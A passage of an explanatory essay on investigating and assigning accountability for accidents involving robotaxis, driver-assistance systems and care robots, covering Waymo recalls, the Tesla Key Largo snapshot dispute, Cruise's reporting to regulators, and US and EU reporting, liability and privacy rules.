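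Nine days later, Knudsen's car and several others had trouble on flooded streets in Atlanta, and one had to be recovered. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before a flash flood advisory went out, although such alerts were only one of the inputs it used. Limits based on weather can protect a car only if someone predicts the flood. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road.

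The company then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, Dallas, Houston, Austin and San Antonio. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that service soon resumed in some of them. The cars returned to San Antonio in September, after updates that included "the ability to detect floodwaters", according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). But the car in the April accident had already detected the water. The update may have made detection more reliable, or the description may be imprecise. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that by October Waymo considered the flooding issues fixed.

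On 18 November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there after cars stopped in the water and blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) takes this as a sign that the problem may be more complicated than it appears. It may also be a different problem from the one in San Antonio, where a car detected water and drove into it anyway. Stopping is less likely to put a car in a creek, but it can delay an ambulance. The fix for driving into water might even have caused the cars to stop in it. To find out, an investigator would need the software versions from both cities and Waymo's tests of each change.

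A similar sequence occurred on freeways. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that in May Waymo also paused highway driving while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones. In July it filed a recall because its cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 17 November California restricted Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company took its cars off freeways everywhere. Three days later it announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for people directing traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

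Frequent changes would help safety if someone outside the company checked the results. Waymo could test every new release on the recorded approaches to the water in San Antonio and Atlanta and send a regulator the results. The regulator could then see before the next storm whether a car would stop too late or in a bad place. NHTSA checks some recalls afterwards, but it opened its query into the school-bus recall almost a year after Waymo installed the fix.

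Other companies also need to learn from these failures. Tesla began offering driverless rides in San Antonio on 9 November. Its engineers can learn from Waymo's public recall report that a car detected floodwater and drove on, but not how the car judged the depth or why it did not stop. Stilgoe calls this kind of arrangement a "privatization of learning" and recommends that companies share data. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought air travel was better placed to pursue safety than any other high-risk system. This secrecy is probably harder to deal with than the frequent software changes, since a company can retest its own software but cannot learn from unpublished reports.

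### Who may investigate

In aviation, everyone knows which agency will investigate a crash. For robots, it depends on the type of robot and the country.

| Robot | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | NTSB for crashes it selects; NHTSA for safety defects | Police; inspectors under the Automated Vehicles Act once its scheme is running | Police; independent safety boards in some countries |
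| Factory robot | OSHA; NIOSH for some deaths | Health and Safety Executive or local council | National labour inspectorates |
| Surgical robot | Food and Drug Administration | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency; a health safety investigator in England | The manufacturer, under a national authority's supervision |
| Home robot | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Office for Product Safety and Standards; local trading standards officers | National product-safety authorities |

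Most of these bodies enforce rules. OSHA can fine an employer, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive can prosecute one, so workers and managers have reason to be careful about what they admit. Only a few investigate as aviation investigators do. The NTSB does so for selected road crashes, and NIOSH has studied some workplace deaths without assigning fault. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body can examine failures in surgery and protects what staff tell it. In 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The move would weaken the separation between investigator and regulator that is considered important in aviation.

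EU law requires independent investigating bodies for air, rail and sea accidents, but not for road accidents. After a serious incident with a surgical robot, the manufacturer normally investigates and the national authority assesses its findings. This process might well reveal a faulty instrument, but it is less likely to reveal a risk that the manufacturer had decided to accept.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to copying aviation. It provides for inspectors who would investigate without assigning blame and would have powers to collect evidence. But their remit covers vehicles authorised under the Act, and the government does not plan to have the full authorisation scheme running until the second half of 2027. As of December 2026, there are therefore no authorised vehicles for them to investigate.

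Home robots have the weakest arrangements for investigating accidents. Product-safety bodies can examine whether a robot is dangerous and have it recalled, but none of them has a duty to find out how a particular person was hurt. If a care agency supplied the robot, a care regulator might look into the accident. If the person had bought the robot and survived, perhaps only the manufacturer would investigate. Under present law, an independent investigation might be required only if the person died. In England and Wales, a coroner would examine the death if it seemed unnatural. The coroner could not rule on anyone's liability but could write to the manufacturer about preventing further deaths.

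This problem is easier to solve than that of explaining a neural network, because lawmakers can extend an existing agency's authority. The NTSB already covers railways, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft and roads. To cover robots, it would need funding, staff who understand them, and probably a rule for choosing cases, since it could not investigate every minor accident in a home.

### Failures within aviation

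Proponents of the comparison sometimes overstate how reliably aviation records its accidents. Searchers had still not found the recorders of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 more than ten years after it disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. In 1997 both recorders on a SilkAir Boeing 737 stopped before it dived into a river in Indonesia, killing all 104 on board. Indonesian investigators could not determine the cause, while the NTSB thought someone had probably put the plane into the dive deliberately. In December 2024 the recorders on a Jeju Air plane stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea, killing 179 people.

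The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious challenge to the comparison, because a second plane crashed even though investigators had data from the first. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An automatic system called MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings, which caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened on the plane's previous flight. That crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS operated and landed safely, but near-miss reporting failed because their maintenance report left out important details.

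Divers recovered the data recorder within days, and the FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS again reacted to a false reading, this time on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane.

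Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in its development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the plane did not know. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Certification therefore did not guarantee the stable, well-understood design that the comparison with robots assumes. A care robot could easily rely on one faulty sensor, as MCAS did, and its manufacturer could easily know things that the regulator does not.

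Within a month of the Lion Air 737 MAX crash, investigators had evidence that pointed to MCAS. But they could only make recommendations, and others decided to keep the planes flying. If robots get an accident investigator but no regulator willing to take them out of service, action on the investigator's findings could be delayed in the same way.

### Safety without accountability

Even if these problems were solved, and a well-funded agency investigated every serious robot accident with full access to the software, one could still object to calling the result accountability, because a no-blame investigation cannot impose consequences on anyone. Winfield and Jirotka present the ethical black box as essential to accountability, but the aviation process they want to use it in was designed for a different purpose.

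Investigators explained the 737 MAX crashes in detail, but prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing pilot accused of misleading the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors later reopened the case, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed it at the Justice Department's request. A relative of someone who died could read exactly how MCAS worked and still feel that nobody had been held accountable for the deaths.

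In aviation, other institutions make the lack of blame easier to accept. Pilots and airlines can lose their licences. Under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty, an airline must compensate the families of passengers killed on international flights up to a fixed limit, even if it was not at fault. It must also pay for losses above that limit unless it shows that the harm was not due to its negligence. A family can receive money without waiting for investigators to find someone at fault. If a government copied only the investigation for care robots, Rose would get a good explanation, and robots would become safer for other people. Anything more for Rose would depend on product law and on whether she could afford to sue.

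Stilgoe warns that companies could use deep learning to avoid "both liability and learning". A no-blame investigation addresses the failure to learn, but a company that cooperated with investigators while disputing every legal claim would still avoid liability.

Defenders of the aviation model reply that learning and accountability need separate processes. If one body tried to do both, witnesses would be less candid, and investigators might stop looking once they had found someone to blame. Neither process could have replaced the other in Tempe, since prosecuting Vasquez did not fix Uber's software and the NTSB's findings did not punish anyone. This reply seems right, but it justifies no-blame investigation only where a separate accountability process exists. After an accident involving a robot in a private home, there may be neither an investigation nor a process for holding anyone accountable.

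### One log for both

Safety investigations and legal proceedings are easier to keep separate when the evidence comes from people than when it comes from machines. A mechanic can talk to a safety investigator in confidence, and a prosecutor can then question him separately under rules that protect against self-incrimination. A robot has only one log, so if the law reserves it for safety investigators, a court loses what may be the only evidence of what the software did. If the log is open to everyone, the company has a reason to record as little as possible.

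That incentive matters even though a robot cannot withhold information out of fear, because engineers decide what it records and lawyers may advise them. Ford recorded some of the BlueCruise data voluntarily, and a company in that position might stop if the extra data kept causing it to lose lawsuits. A legal duty to record would prevent this for the required data, but not for the additional records that help to explain an unusual failure, such as the network's scores for objects it ignored.

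One solution is to treat what the machine recorded differently from what people say about it. Both processes would get identical copies of the sensor readings, commands and software versions, while safety investigators would keep an engineer's explanation to them confidential. Aviation law already makes a similar distinction, generally protecting cockpit conversations more strongly than speed and altitude readings. A robot's log contains both kinds of record. Joint angles resemble flight data, but an audio recording of Rose talking in her kitchen, or a remote agent's messages during a shift, is closer to a cockpit conversation.

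The division does not work perfectly, because raw data often means little without the engineer's explanation. Suppose the log from San Antonio contained a setting that made the car favour moving over stopping on fast roads. A safety investigator would want the engineer who chose it to explain what danger she had in mind and what she had not thought of. If someone had died, a prosecutor with the same log would want to know who approved the setting. The engineer's interview might be confidential, but she would know that the prosecutor could find her name in the software's change history, and she might say less to both.

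## Who may read the record

Safety investigators and prosecutors usually have to get a robot's log from the company whose product is under suspicion. Even a complete log does nothing for accountability if that company decides who reads it. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash in Florida, the plaintiffs needed five and a half years to get the most important file.

### The missing snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

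After such a crash, the car's computer compresses its data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company's servers. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video that shows what the software detected and where it planned to drive. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car sent its snapshot immediately and that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

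The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found video from the front cameras and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the journey, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

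The plaintiffs got the data from the car instead. The Florida Highway Patrol still had two of the car's computers and released them in August 2024. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that the computer might then update its software and overwrite the deleted file. He worked from an exact copy of the memory, and within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

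The file could have been lost earlier, when a police investigator took both computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash. A technician there copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

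### Mistake or concealment

Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. The plaintiffs believed Tesla had hidden the file and tried to destroy it. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent. She ruled that Tesla had negligently failed to find data it had possessed since the start of the case, and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing that data. She refused to punish Tesla by declaring the car defective. Such a severe sanction requires bad faith and real damage to the other side's case, and the plaintiffs had the file three months before the trial.

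At trial, a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs' reconstruction expert also told jurors that Tesla had deleted data. This testimony is hard to reconcile with the judge's order, which states that the snapshot was on Tesla's servers all along. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data.

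A company's intent matters a great deal in deciding how to punish it, but much less to a family that needs the file, because the family goes without it whether the company lies or searches the wrong index. The family would also have had no way to show that the file existed if the police had scrapped the car's computers.

### What the snapshot showed

The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) adds that the car had also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. The car gave McGee no audible warning of these obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact,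 with a visual alert but no stated cause.

At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. If the Model S had started braking 170 feet from the Tahoe, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit it at about 15 mph. If it had started at 116 feet, it would have hit it at 37 mph. The plaintiffs also said other logs, which Tesla had produced late, would prove that the radar detected the Tahoe from over 350 feet away. A car braking that hard from 62 mph needs about 180 feet to stop, so the claim was important to whether the software could have prevented the collision altogether.

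Tesla drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at his speed. In its motion, Tesla called him extremely reckless because he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee knew the car would not stop for stop signs, but he testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

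Data from McGee's earlier trips supported both sides. In three months, he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in park and then back in drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. This is strong evidence against him, but it also shows that Tesla had a record of him repeatedly misusing Autopilot and did not significantly restrict his use of it.

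In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including a little over $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked for a new trial, partly because of the dispute over the snapshot. Bloom had ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla has a point, since losing a file after a crash does not affect how dangerous the car was beforehand. One of the plaintiffs' own experts told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

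Bloom rejected Tesla's request in a decision made public in February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' answer that jurors had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness in November 2026, when the appeal was still pending.

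In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson draws on the case to advise owners to make their insurer keep a wrecked Tesla until they know what happened. Keeping the car may not be enough, because Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today. If he is right, families in future cases will have to rely on Tesla to search for the data.

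### The video of the Cruise crash

Regulators, like the private plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, can fail to see what a company has recorded. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

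Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning and had video of it. The table shows what each authority first received and what it did later.

| Authority | What it got at first | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting on 3 October at which, the DMV says, the video ended when the car first stopped; the full video ten days later | Suspension of its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
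| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging; the full video on 19 October | $112,500 penalty in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Written crash reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | Came in later, over the false report to NHTSA | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, with prosecution deferred |

Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review the affair, concluded that employees tried to play the whole video in their meetings with officials, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly. The employees did not mention the dragging aloud. Both sides may therefore have described the DMV meeting honestly. The DMV first heard about the dragging from another government agency.

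An official with a copy of the file could have replayed it after the meeting. A company should therefore have to hand over its recordings, because when it only shows them in a meeting, what officials notice depends too much on chance and on what the presenter chooses to point out.

The authorities penalised Cruise for giving them a bad account, so they did not have to establish who caused the woman's injuries. The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is little for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited the time and money the business would need.

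### A log that cleared the software

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight past the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced partial automation system (Associated Press, 2026). Local authorities also reported at first that driver assistance had been engaged, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

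Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, published some of the car's data. In a post reproduced by Transport Topics (2026), he wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, had reached 73 mph and was still pressing the pedal after the crash. On 15 July, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed the override and the 100% pedal position, and reported a speed above 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

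The first reports were more incomplete than wrong, because the NTSB also writes that the driver had engaged the system. A driver can override automation without switching it off. In Key Largo, the car kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator. Engadget writes that the driver's acceleration in Katy disabled the system, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not include that claim.

Outsiders could have checked some of Elluswamy's claims without trusting Tesla. The standard items in an event data recorder include accelerator position and speed, and US rules require carmakers to ensure that anyone can buy a tool to read the recorder. A sheriff's office or an expert for Avila's family could use one if they had access to the car. Security cameras also filmed the car, so an engineer could estimate its speed from the time it took to travel between two fixed points.

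The status of Full Self-Driving is harder to check. The US rule does not require the recorder to store it, so outsiders would probably need Tesla's data and its help interpreting them. The NTSB relied on "electronic data recovered from the vehicle" but does not specify which device the data came from or who decoded them. Tesla is a party to the investigation. It lost that position in the Mountain View case for publishing information early, but in this investigation the NTSB still listed it as a party three weeks after Elluswamy's post.

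There is therefore good evidence that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which probably explains the speed. Avila's family has sued Tesla, claiming that the automation should have detected the end of the road and stopped the car, and the evidence does not settle everything in that lawsuit. The driver also needs access to the data. Covering Katy reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published anything.

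Within three days, Tesla published the data that cleared its software, while the Key Largo plaintiffs waited years for data that was partly unfavourable to the company. The difference does not prove bad faith, because the snapshot may have been hard to find. But a company that can choose which logs to publish, and when, will shape what the public believes about its machines even if every log is accurate. A fairer rule would require companies to release the same items, by the same deadline, after every serious crash.

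### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order comes closest to such a rule. Companies must report a crash within five days if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they must include many of the less serious crashes in monthly reports. Because of the 30-second window, a company cannot leave out a crash by arguing that the driver took over just before the impact. The Katy crash would be reportable if the driver pressed the accelerator less than 30 seconds before hitting the house.

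The company files a form with a short narrative and does not have to attach the log. NHTSA can demand the log later, as it did with Waymo, but a victim's family cannot use the order to get it. Regulators also need other evidence to catch a misleading form, as with Cruise, whose reports looked complete to anyone who had not seen the video.

The public can read even less of the record than the regulator can. NHTSA allows companies to keep three fields out of its public data, including the software version and the narrative, and Tesla claimed confidentiality for all three. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld information. In 2025, Tesla asked the court to keep it secret, arguing that competitors could use it to judge how well each software version performed.

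This argument is plausible for the software version. A competitor who matched hundreds of crashes to versions would learn which updates had worked, and might find that useful. But the same comparison would help the public see whether an update had made the cars safer. The argument is much weaker for the narrative, which mostly describes events any bystander could have seen, such as a car reversing into a parked van. Waymo, which competes with Tesla, lets NHTSA publish such narratives. NHTSA could publish every narrative immediately and withhold the version numbers for perhaps a year.

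### Incident reports in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they happen. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

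The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a care robot were covered by this rule, its maker would have to be careful about switching on a damaged robot, because the software might update itself. Greentheonly had the same worry about the Tesla.

The article is of limited use to victims seeking information. It does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the injured person, and the authority must protect the confidential information it receives. The provider is the first to judge whether its own system was a likely cause. Robotaxis come under separate vehicle laws, and injuries from medical devices are reported under the rules for those devices. Because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, a robot maker is unlikely to have to file one of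 these reports before December 2027.

### How the daughter could sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does more for the injured person. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody at the company was careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways.

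Suppose a care robot bought in 2027 runs into a woman lying half under a blanket and breaks her hip. Her daughter, who acts for her, knows nothing about neural networks. She could proceed like this:

1. She chooses a defendant. This is normally the manufacturer, but if it is based outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative there.
2. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Hospital records, photographs of the bruises and the neighbour's statement that the robot was still moving might be sufficient.
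3. She asks the court to order disclosure. Her lawyer lists the log from the hour before the collision, the software version, the detection threshold, and any tests with people lying down. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate.
4. She asks for the material in a form she can understand. The court may require this if the cost is reasonable, so the company might have to provide a timeline in plain language and a key to codes such as 0020.
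5. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury.

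The daughter's case is hardest when the company discloses everything and the evidence is still too complicated. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Suppose her expert runs the robot's network on 200 pictures of people under blankets and it misses 120. The expert can't explain why the network fails, but the test shows that the robot is likely to be unsafe around people on the floor. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example with a log showing that the robot was standing still when the woman broke her hip.

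Manufacturers object that weak claims will force them to open their files, and that they will pay for accidents their products did not cause. The plausibility test and the right to rebut partly protect them. The burden is also fair, because the manufacturer can rerun its own software and the daughter cannot.

In the Key Largo case, Bloom would not treat the car as defective without proof of bad faith. The presumption in the directive's disclosure rule does not mention bad faith, so a European court might apply it to a company that had merely failed to find a file. This penalty is milder than the one Bloom refused, since the company can still prove that its product was safe, but it would give companies a reason to keep a working index.

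The directive requires a company to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so if the robot stored nothing, the company has little to hand over. The daughter could try to use the missing log as evidence of a broken safety rule, but the company would answer that a recorder does not prevent accidents. She would also need money for a lawyer and an expert before she won anything. The directive covers defective products, so if a care agency had misused a robot that was not defective, she would have to prove the agency's fault under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive that would have helped with evidence in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

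### Trade secrets

Companies have good reason to keep some of this material from competitors. Waymo and Tesla have spent years and large sums on software that a competitor could copy if it had the network file. But the information people need after an accident is often less sensitive. The daughter mainly needs to know what the robot detected and did on one afternoon, which would hardly help another company build a robot. Her expert needs the network and its settings, but can test them on the company's premises or on a computer that the court controls.

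Under the directive, courts can already protect a trade secret by, for example, limiting who may read a document or holding part of a hearing in private. Secrecy should therefore rarely prevent disclosure to a court, though it can justify restricting who else gets the material.

Those restrictions hurt people outside the case. Bloom's order on the snapshot, which has the word "sealed" in its title, explains how Tesla's index could miss a file that was on its servers. The next family suing Tesla would want to know that. Private settlements hide even more. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a large confidential offer because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Other families may not be able to afford to refuse. A court could keep the software secret while publishing the facts of the accident and how the company handled the evidence.

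### Cameras in the home

In a home, access to the log can also harm the people it records. A care robot may film a woman undressing, her grandchildren playing and her cleaner at work. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that private pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up on social media after workers labelled them as training data. The manufacturer said the people in the pictures had agreed to the data collection, but they can hardly have expected the pictures to appear on social media.

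Privacy law can also help an injured person get the log. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and it normally has a month to respond. The woman could request the footage of her fall, provided this didn't violate the cleaner's privacy. The regulation does not cover dead people's data, so if she had died, her daughter might have no such right. The EU's Data Act also gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. This probably covers the scanner readings, but it may not cover results the software derived from them, such as the score of 0.3.

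In the United States, a 2015 law makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the owner or lessee. Others generally need that person's consent or a court order to read it, with some exceptions such as federal safety investigations. The law does not cover the much richer data that a car sends to its manufacturer. It also gives no direct right to the data to people outside the car, such as Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing by the road and did not own the Tesla that recorded them.

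Investigators can avoid most of the conflict between privacy and access by requesting only the data and period each question requires. They may need an hour of video to find out whether the robot hit the woman. Finding out whether it had been passing closer to her chair every day requires a month of position data but no images. The company can blur visitors' faces unless their identities matter to the case.

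The recorder could encrypt the video so that opening it requires two keys, one held by the robot's owner or someone she has chosen and the other by an independent body. The manufacturer would have neither key, so it could not search the footage for near misses or use it to train its next network without asking her. That would slow down some useful safety work, but it would stop the company from being the first and perhaps the only party to see the evidence. A court would still need the power to open the video over the owner's objection, because the person the robot knocks over may be a visitor.
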